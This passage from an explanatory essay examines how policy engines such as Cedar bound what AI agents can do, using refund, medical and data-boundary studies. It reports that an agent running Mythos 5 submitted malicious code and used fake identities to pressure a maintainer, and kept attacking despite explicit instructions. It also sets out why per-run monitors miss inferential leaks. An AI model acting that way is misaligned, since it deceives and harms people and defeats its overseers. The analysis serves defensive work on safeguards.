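The 74% also comes from two benchmark policies and a medical policy generated by language models, not from a survey of company policies. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of the medical policy's 88 rules, and the other 38 came from a small sample of the output of an automated hazard analysis. The researchers generated the policy this way partly to avoid favouring rules that were easy to enforce, but no hospital wrote or approved it.

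### A medical policy translated two ways

Hong and colleagues considered 34 of the 88 medical rules enforceable and coded 23 of them by hand. The benchmark already implemented one of the other 11, and the remaining ten required medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

They then ran GPT-5 on 300 ordinary medical tasks. With the rules only in its prompt, the agent broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23% of tasks, and in 62% of tasks where a simulated user tried to make it misbehave. With the checks in place, violations fell to zero, because the checks reject every call that breaks one of those rules. Success on the ordinary tasks rose from 59% to 67%. The researchers attribute this increase to the agent reading the error message when a call is rejected and trying again in a permitted way.

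In June 2026, researchers at the company Sondera published *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, which fed the same 88-rule policy to a pipeline much like AgentCore's. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rules in Cedar, Cedar's tools checked the draft for invalid, empty and conflicting rules, and a smaller model judged whether it matched the original text. Claude Opus 4.7 added rules copied from the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server. The researchers then replayed recorded runs through the finished policies and counted how many runs the policies would have blocked.

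| Runs that tried to write to a medical record | Ordinary tasks blocked | Adversarial tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Typed tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Typed tools with Hong and colleagues' checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Sondera's researchers interpret the high rates as evidence that their policies cover more of the written document than the 23 hand-coded rules. But the policies blocked 98% of the ordinary runs that contained a write and 100% of the adversarial ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. A single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked all of both.

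Some of these denials may be correct. The written policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any write, and an agent can break that rule during an ordinary task. The two Cedar rules for this requirement produced the most denials, 416 each. Both test the same attribute, which a program sets after looking for a confirmation in the conversation. If that program missed some confirmations, the rules would have blocked valid writes too, and the block rate doesn't show how often this happened.

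The policies also blocked many runs that only read data. With typed tools, they blocked 173 of the 300 ordinary runs, although only 79 of those contained a write. This contradicts the paper's statement that runs without a write can't be blocked. One likely cause is a rule that forbids further calls after a tool error, which fired 346 times. If a rejected call counts as an error, this rule would also prevent the retries that Hong and colleagues credit for their agent's better results.

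Under another rule, if an order for a medical service states a priority, it must be "stat", meaning immediate. The written policy is nearly the opposite, since it forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for that. Sondera's researchers note that they took the "stat" rule from the tool server and that it doesn't follow from the policy text. The rule fired 280 times. Together, the two rules mean that an agent can place a routine order only by leaving the priority out.

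### What "coverage" should count

Coverage could mean the share of written requirements that the policies enforce, but Sondera's paper doesn't report that share. According to a comment in its policy file, the document has 56 statements, not 88, and the Cedar rules leave out four of its eight sections because enforcing those would need a classifier. The rules labelled as coming from the text trace back to 17 statements. One statement can contain several requirements, so these counts aren't directly comparable with 23 of 88, but they make the claim of much broader coverage hard to confirm.

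A requirement can also have a Cedar rule and still not be fully enforced. One generated rule is described as blocking clinical data requests that have no patient identifier, but its condition matches only requests that set the identifier to `null`. If the agent leaves the field out, the rule doesn't apply. The policy set starts with a rule that permits everything, so the engine then allows the call unless another rule blocks it.

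The paper says it measured coverage, not usefulness, and warns that overly strict policies lead developers to turn protections off. Replaying old runs couldn't have measured usefulness, because a recorded agent can't respond to a denial by asking for the missing confirmation. Hong and colleagues could measure usefulness because they ran their agent live.

The Sondera results would have been easier to interpret if the study had also used floors, as AutoCedar does, to specify which writes the policies must allow. A rule that forbids every write would then have failed immediately, because it would block required writes such as a confirmed prescription for the right patient. A clinician would still have to decide which writes to require.

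## From permitted requests to harm in the world

Even if the retailer's gateway checked every call, the attributes were true, and the policies matched what their authors meant, the retailer could still lose money. Suppose Ana asks for a $60 refund on shoes she bought three weeks ago. The engine correctly allows the refund, and Ana keeps the shoes. To rule out cases like this, the retailer also needs the premise that every request the policies allow is harmless.

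### Why a solver can't prove it

A solver's formula contains amounts, dates, tags and text, but nothing about what happens after the tool runs. Let w be the state of the world when the engine decides, including facts that no system has recorded, such as where the shoes are. The solver's result and the retailer's premise are then different statements:

- Proved: for every (r, d) in permits(C), P(r, d).
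- Needed: for every (r, d) in permits(C) and every w that can occur with them, carrying out r in w does no harm.

The needed statement follows from the proved one only if no request with property P does harm in any such w. This condition links a request's attributes to harm, and the evidence for it has to come from knowledge of refunds and customers rather than from Cedar.

Sometimes no policy can guarantee that its decisions avoid harm. Suppose Ana has either sent the shoes back or kept them, and nobody has recorded which. The request and the stored data are the same in both cases, so the engine's decision is too. If it allows the refund, the retailer may pay for shoes that Ana kept, and if it denies the refund, the retailer may withhold money it owes her. This applies to any language in which decisions are based on the request and the stored data, including Rego.

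An attribute that records whether the warehouse has scanned the parcel would separate these two worlds, but it wouldn't distinguish a parcel of shoes from a parcel of old newspapers. The retailer could add an attribute called `harmless` to its schema, and a solver could prove that the engine never allows a request without it. But a person or program would have to set its value for each request by predicting the consequences.

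### Strong and weak bridges

A proof that the policy enforces the $500 limit also shows the most that one refund call can cost, because the refund tool pays out the amount in the call. This depends on a few ordinary facts, such as the tool paying in dollars and adding no bonus. Withholding a tool works similarly. If the gateway is the only route to the customer database and offers no way to delete records, the agent can't delete any.

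A rule that lets the agent email only addresses at the retailer's own domain gives weak assurance that no customer data leaks. The domain determines where a message goes first, but the harm depends on what the message contains and who ends up reading it. The address may belong to a mailing list with outside subscribers, or to a colleague who shouldn't see the data. The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as an email sending Ana her own receipt.

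A useful test is whether someone who controlled the agent could do the harm while keeping the attribute within its permitted values. Limiting each request to less than $500 prevents an attacker from taking $5,000 in one call, but the domain rule would not stop an attacker with access to an internal mailbox from receiving the whole customer list.

### Free text in a permitted email

Suppose the agent is allowed to email customers about their own orders. A policy can check the address, but the body is a single string. It might contain another customer's phone number, a promise of a discount that doesn't exist, or a link to a fake login page.

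Ordinary requests can carry malicious content, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During a cybersecurity test, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, a human maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no real-world harm. Submitting code and posting comments are normal uses of a site like GitHub, so a rule that permitted both would have allowed the agent's submissions and comments regardless of their content.

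A finer attribute can help when text has a recognizable form. Jinno lists more than 30 kinds of sensitive information that AgentCore's classifiers can look for, including passwords and AWS access keys. A sentence that reveals next month's product launch has no such form, and a classifier would need information about the company's plans to recognize it as a secret.

Some systems ask a language model to assess attributes more closely related to harm. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model answers five questions about each request, including whether the action is risky, whether the tool is necessary for the user's goal and whether the arguments fit that goal. Fixed rules then determine the decision. The question about arguments matters because an email tool may be necessary even when the recipient's address comes from an attacker's document. *ActGov* (2026) similarly restricts the model to choosing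 from a fixed list of values and uses rules for the decision.

These designs keep the rules simple enough to analyze, and what the rules check is closer to actual harm. But as with classifier scores, a proof doesn't cover whether the model's answers are right. The designs also require an extra model call, and the model can misjudge text written to mislead it.

Some evidence suggests that asking an agent separately whether an action would cause harm is better than trusting it to consider harm as it works. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July incident in simulation and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said when asked directly that attacking would harm a real person. But it took about four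 additions on average before it gave that answer more than half the time, and every model in the study gave some invalid reasons when asked whether the maintainer was real.

A narrower tool avoids the judgment. Instead of `send_email(to, body)`, the retailer could offer `send_refund_notice(order_id)`, which fills in a fixed template and takes the address from the order record. The agent then has nowhere to write a secret or a false promise. But someone has to write a template for each kind of message, and the agent can't email an answer to an unusual question. The retailer could have a person approve those answers. Because of approval fatigue, Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the volume of approvals rises.

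### Commands and queries in a single argument

The same problem is worse for a tool such as `run_sql(query)`, because the query string is itself a program. A rule that blocks queries containing "delete" would stop a harmless search for customer notes that contain the word, and it would miss other ways to change data.

SQL has a fixed grammar, so the policy can test finer attributes. A program in front of the engine can parse each query to determine which tables and columns it uses and whether it changes anything. The retailer would then rely on this program to interpret every query exactly as the database does, and would have to deny any query the program can't parse.

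Shell commands are harder because a command such as `python report.py` names a program without showing what it does, and an agent that can write files can change the program before running it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) presents a system that derives facts about a tool from its description, execution traces, observed effects and source code, and applies rules to those facts. This works best for a tool with one job and less well for a general shell, which can do almost anything the account it runs under can do.

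For most business agents, it's therefore better to replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as `get_order(order_id)`. The agent can then no longer answer questions nobody planned for, though companies often give agents SQL for that purpose. If the agent needs that ability, the retailer can limit what queries and commands can do instead of restricting their text. A database account with read-only access to certain rows enforces that limit however the agent phrases its query, and a sandbox without a network connection keeps a shell command from sending data out. Both require a second set of permissions, which the retailer has to keep consistent with its Cedar policies and analyze separately.

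### Small refunds that add up

A temporal cap can stop an agent from issuing ten $400 refunds in one day, but it limits only the total it counts. With a limit of $1,000 per customer per day, an agent could still pay one customer nearly $30,000 over a month, or pay a thousand customers nearly $1 million in a day.

Adding the order's price to the request as an attribute helps a great deal here, because the engine can then enforce Brooker's limits, which keep total refunds within total sales. A narrower tool would have a similar effect if it took only an order number, refunded the full price and refused a second refund on the same order. Partial refunds would then need another route, perhaps through a member of staff.

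*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences in which an agent may take each step but the combination breaks a wider policy. In 22 of 60 runs, an open-weights model made permitted disclosures that together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task didn't measurably reduce this, but one that tracked the combination eliminated it. This second guard requires someone to specify which combinations matter and keep a reliable record of what the agent has already disclosed.

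### What Redpanda's experiment measured

Redpanda's boundary uses Cedar to allow or deny calls, but it can also narrow a query before it runs, drop records from the result, remove fields and mask values in the remaining text. This can keep sensitive data from the model even when the call is permitted.

Millstone and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks in imitations of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran every task three times in each of 17 conditions, which each paired a model with a form of protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison used 1,704 of these trials. It gave all four models the same prompt, with six rules for handling data, and added the boundary in half of its conditions.

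The main measure was "trace failure", meaning that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through. Program logs showed whether any of these had happened. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had revealed a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

| Outcome | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and boundary |
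|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Protected fact revealed, according to the judge | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The tasks came in 35 groups of related scenarios. Most groups had only one task, and the largest had 12. The researchers also compared the same tasks with and without the boundary, weighting each group equally so that the large groups would not dominate. By this measure, the boundary reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Safe and useful completions rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2), or by 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2) with GPT-5 as the judge.

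With the boundary, agents fulfilled fewer tasks but completed more of them safely and usefully, because "fulfilled" counts any job the agent finished, including those the policy should have stopped and those in which protected data reached the model. With prompt rules alone, agents fulfilled 79.1% of trials, but most of these involved such a failure. With the boundary, nearly every fulfilled task was also safe. Twelve of the 71 tasks involved a request that the policy denied or held for approval, and agents with the boundary fulfilled none of them, which alone limits their fulfilment to 83%.

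Some of the remaining loss was unintended. Agents with the boundary had a fulfillment rate of 90.0% on the five tasks where it changed nothing, and 71.7% on the 54 where it altered the query or the result. The test set concentrates on situations where the policy should intervene, so these figures don't show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

A comparison shows that allowing and denying calls accounted for little of the gain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, trace failures occurred in 61.9% of trials under prompt rules alone. Controls that could deny a call, narrow a query or drop whole records reduced the rate only to 53.3%. Removing sensitive fields then lowered it to 30.6%, masking other fields and restricting writes lowered it to 11.4%, and masking sensitive patterns in text lowered it to zero. A system that could only allow or deny calls would presumably have done much worse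 than the headline figure.

The boundary also reduced trace failures when, on 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could adapt its requests for up to 15 turns. Trace failures occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the boundary.

The near-zero rate of trace failures isn't very surprising, because trace failures are mostly what the boundary is designed to prevent. If the policy labels a field as protected and the boundary removes it, that field can't reach the model. The judge's verdict on revealed facts is closer to a measure of actual harm, and by that measure the rate fell from 8.8% to 1.6%.

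The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of the system. They tested a simplified prototype on invented records in mock services. A fault in one mock service affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but excluding those trials changed the reduction in trace failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Language models judged the answers, and no person reviewed their disagreements. Live services with messier data could expose gaps that the mock services didn't.

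### Secrets inferred from permitted answers

In the remaining leaks in Redpanda's experiment, the boundary withheld the protected value each time, but the agent inferred something about it. In four final answers, the agent worked out a protected email address from information it was allowed to see, including the person's name. In another trial, it filtered records by a hidden field and learned about the field's contents from the number of results.

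Pandey and colleagues prove that some leaks of this kind are invisible to any monitor that looks at one run at a time. Their example is an assistant that may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is busy on Monday and free on Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but someone who knows the pattern can tell from the offer whether there is an interview.

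For a run t, let task(t) be what the user asked for, allowed(t) the information that the reply may depend on, and out(t) what the assistant discloses. The privacy rule covers every pair of runs t and t′:

if task(t) = task(t′) and allowed(t) = allowed(t′), then out(t) = out(t′)

The proof is that any run has the same output as itself, so a single run can never break the rule. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't reject any run. This holds even for a perfect classifier with unlimited computing power, so using a finer attribute of the request doesn't help.

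A monitor could block every reply after the assistant has read a private appointment, but this would also block nearly all legitimate replies. Comparing two runs that differ only in the private detail works better. When nine language models were shown the actions of such a leak one at a time, they approved almost all of them. The same models flagged the leak when shown both runs together. To make this comparison, a company would have to rerun the agent with the private detail changed, which at least doubles the cost. A language model's answers also vary at random, so a difference between two runs is only statistical evidence of a leak.

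A simpler option is to have the calendar tool return only "free" or "busy", so that the assistant can't base its offer on a reason it never received. But the assistant can then no longer move a less important meeting to make room. For databases, Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding counts, refusing to report on very small groups and limiting the number of queries, but they tested none of these. They also warn that a ban on filtering by hidden fields would disable legitimate rules about which records a user may see.

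Even a leak that no monitor can catch happens only if an agent produces it. In an offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of failure Pandey and colleagues tested. That protection came from the model's own behaviour, so a company can't assume that the next model will behave the same way.

### Harm in conversation

Suppose Ana asks whether she can still return a pair of boots, and the agent tells her the deadline has passed when she has 20 days left. She doesn't return them and loses the refund. The agent made no tool call, so the engine had nothing to evaluate.

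In some jobs, an agent does much of its work by telling people what to do. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes telephone-company support in which the agent diagnoses a fault, tells the customer what to try and checks the result, sometimes without changing anything itself. About half of the requirements in the telephone-support policy concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in airline and retail policies.

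The researchers ran GPT-5.4 four times on each of 114 simulated support tasks. Without a safeguard, it succeeded in all four attempts on 19.3% of tasks. Adding a second model that checked only proposed changes raised this to 20.2%. The researchers' own system, in which a second model follows the whole conversation and tells the agent which step comes next, reached 61.4%. This system requires an extra model call before each reply. It makes success more likely but can't guarantee it, because the agent can ignore the advice.

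Classifiers can also score the text of a conversation, and AWS's gateway can check calls to agents and models as well as tools. But a harmless-sounding sentence that states the wrong deadline would pass a test for abuse or prompt injection. For a few important facts, the retailer can have ordinary code look up the answer and show it directly to the customer. This makes the chat less natural and covers only the questions the retailer anticipated.

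### Harm from a denial

A policy that denies everything satisfies every ceiling, and a solver will confirm this. Such a policy also keeps Ana from getting money the retailer owes her. In other settings, a denial can do more damage than the action it prevents, for example if a hospital's agent can't order an urgent drug.

Kang and colleagues also measured this drawback on simulated airline tasks. One safeguard turned the airline's policy into program code that checked each proposed change. It raised the agent's success rate at refusing forbidden changes from 86.5% to 96.9% but lowered its success rate at making permitted changes from 43.3% to 21.2%. The decline came from tasks that the agent completed only some of the time, since the share it completed in all four attempts was 19.2% with or without the checks.

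Strict rules don't always have the same effect. Hong and colleagues' checks helped their medical agent complete more tasks, whereas the Sondera policies blocked nearly every run that tried to write to a record.

Better information can help a safeguard stop forbidden changes without blocking as many permitted ones. In the airline tests, a safeguard that used a language model to read the whole conversation before each change refused every forbidden change. Success on permitted changes was 44.2%, about the same as with no safeguard. To use this safeguard, the company would have to rely on a model's judgment instead of fixed code. *ActGov* keeps fixed rules and replays records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict. AutoCedar's floors guarantee access, but only for requests that someone has specified in advance.

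Sending doubtful cases to a person is often the best compromise for refunds, where a delay of a few hours does little harm, but the same delay may hurt a patient who urgently needs a prescription.

### What a bound is worth

Developers of policy engines can fairly reply that they never promised harmless agents. AWS claims that its gateway enforces the rules consistently however the customer built the agent. If the conditions about routing and attributes hold, this consistency is useful even if some permitted requests do harm, just as employee spending limits are useful to a company that hasn't proved every purchase is wise.

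If an attacker gains complete control of the retailer's agent and there are no limits on refunds, the attacker can take everything in the payment account. With a $500 limit on each refund and a company-wide cap of $20,000 a day, the retailer knows the most it can lose before someone checks the accounts the next morning. It can then decide whether to insure against that loss or lower the cap. The maximum loss stays the same when the retailer switches to a new model.

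An instruction to the model provides no such bound. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's notes, the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 simulated runs. That is far fewer than before, but nobody can use that result to calculate the most harm the next run might do.

Bounds are less informative when the harm has no natural unit. Redpanda's boundary can limit a call to 100 records, so copying a list of 50,000 customers would take at least 500 calls, which gives the retailer time to notice. But a single record is enough to cause harm if it contains the home address of a customer who is hiding from a violent partner.
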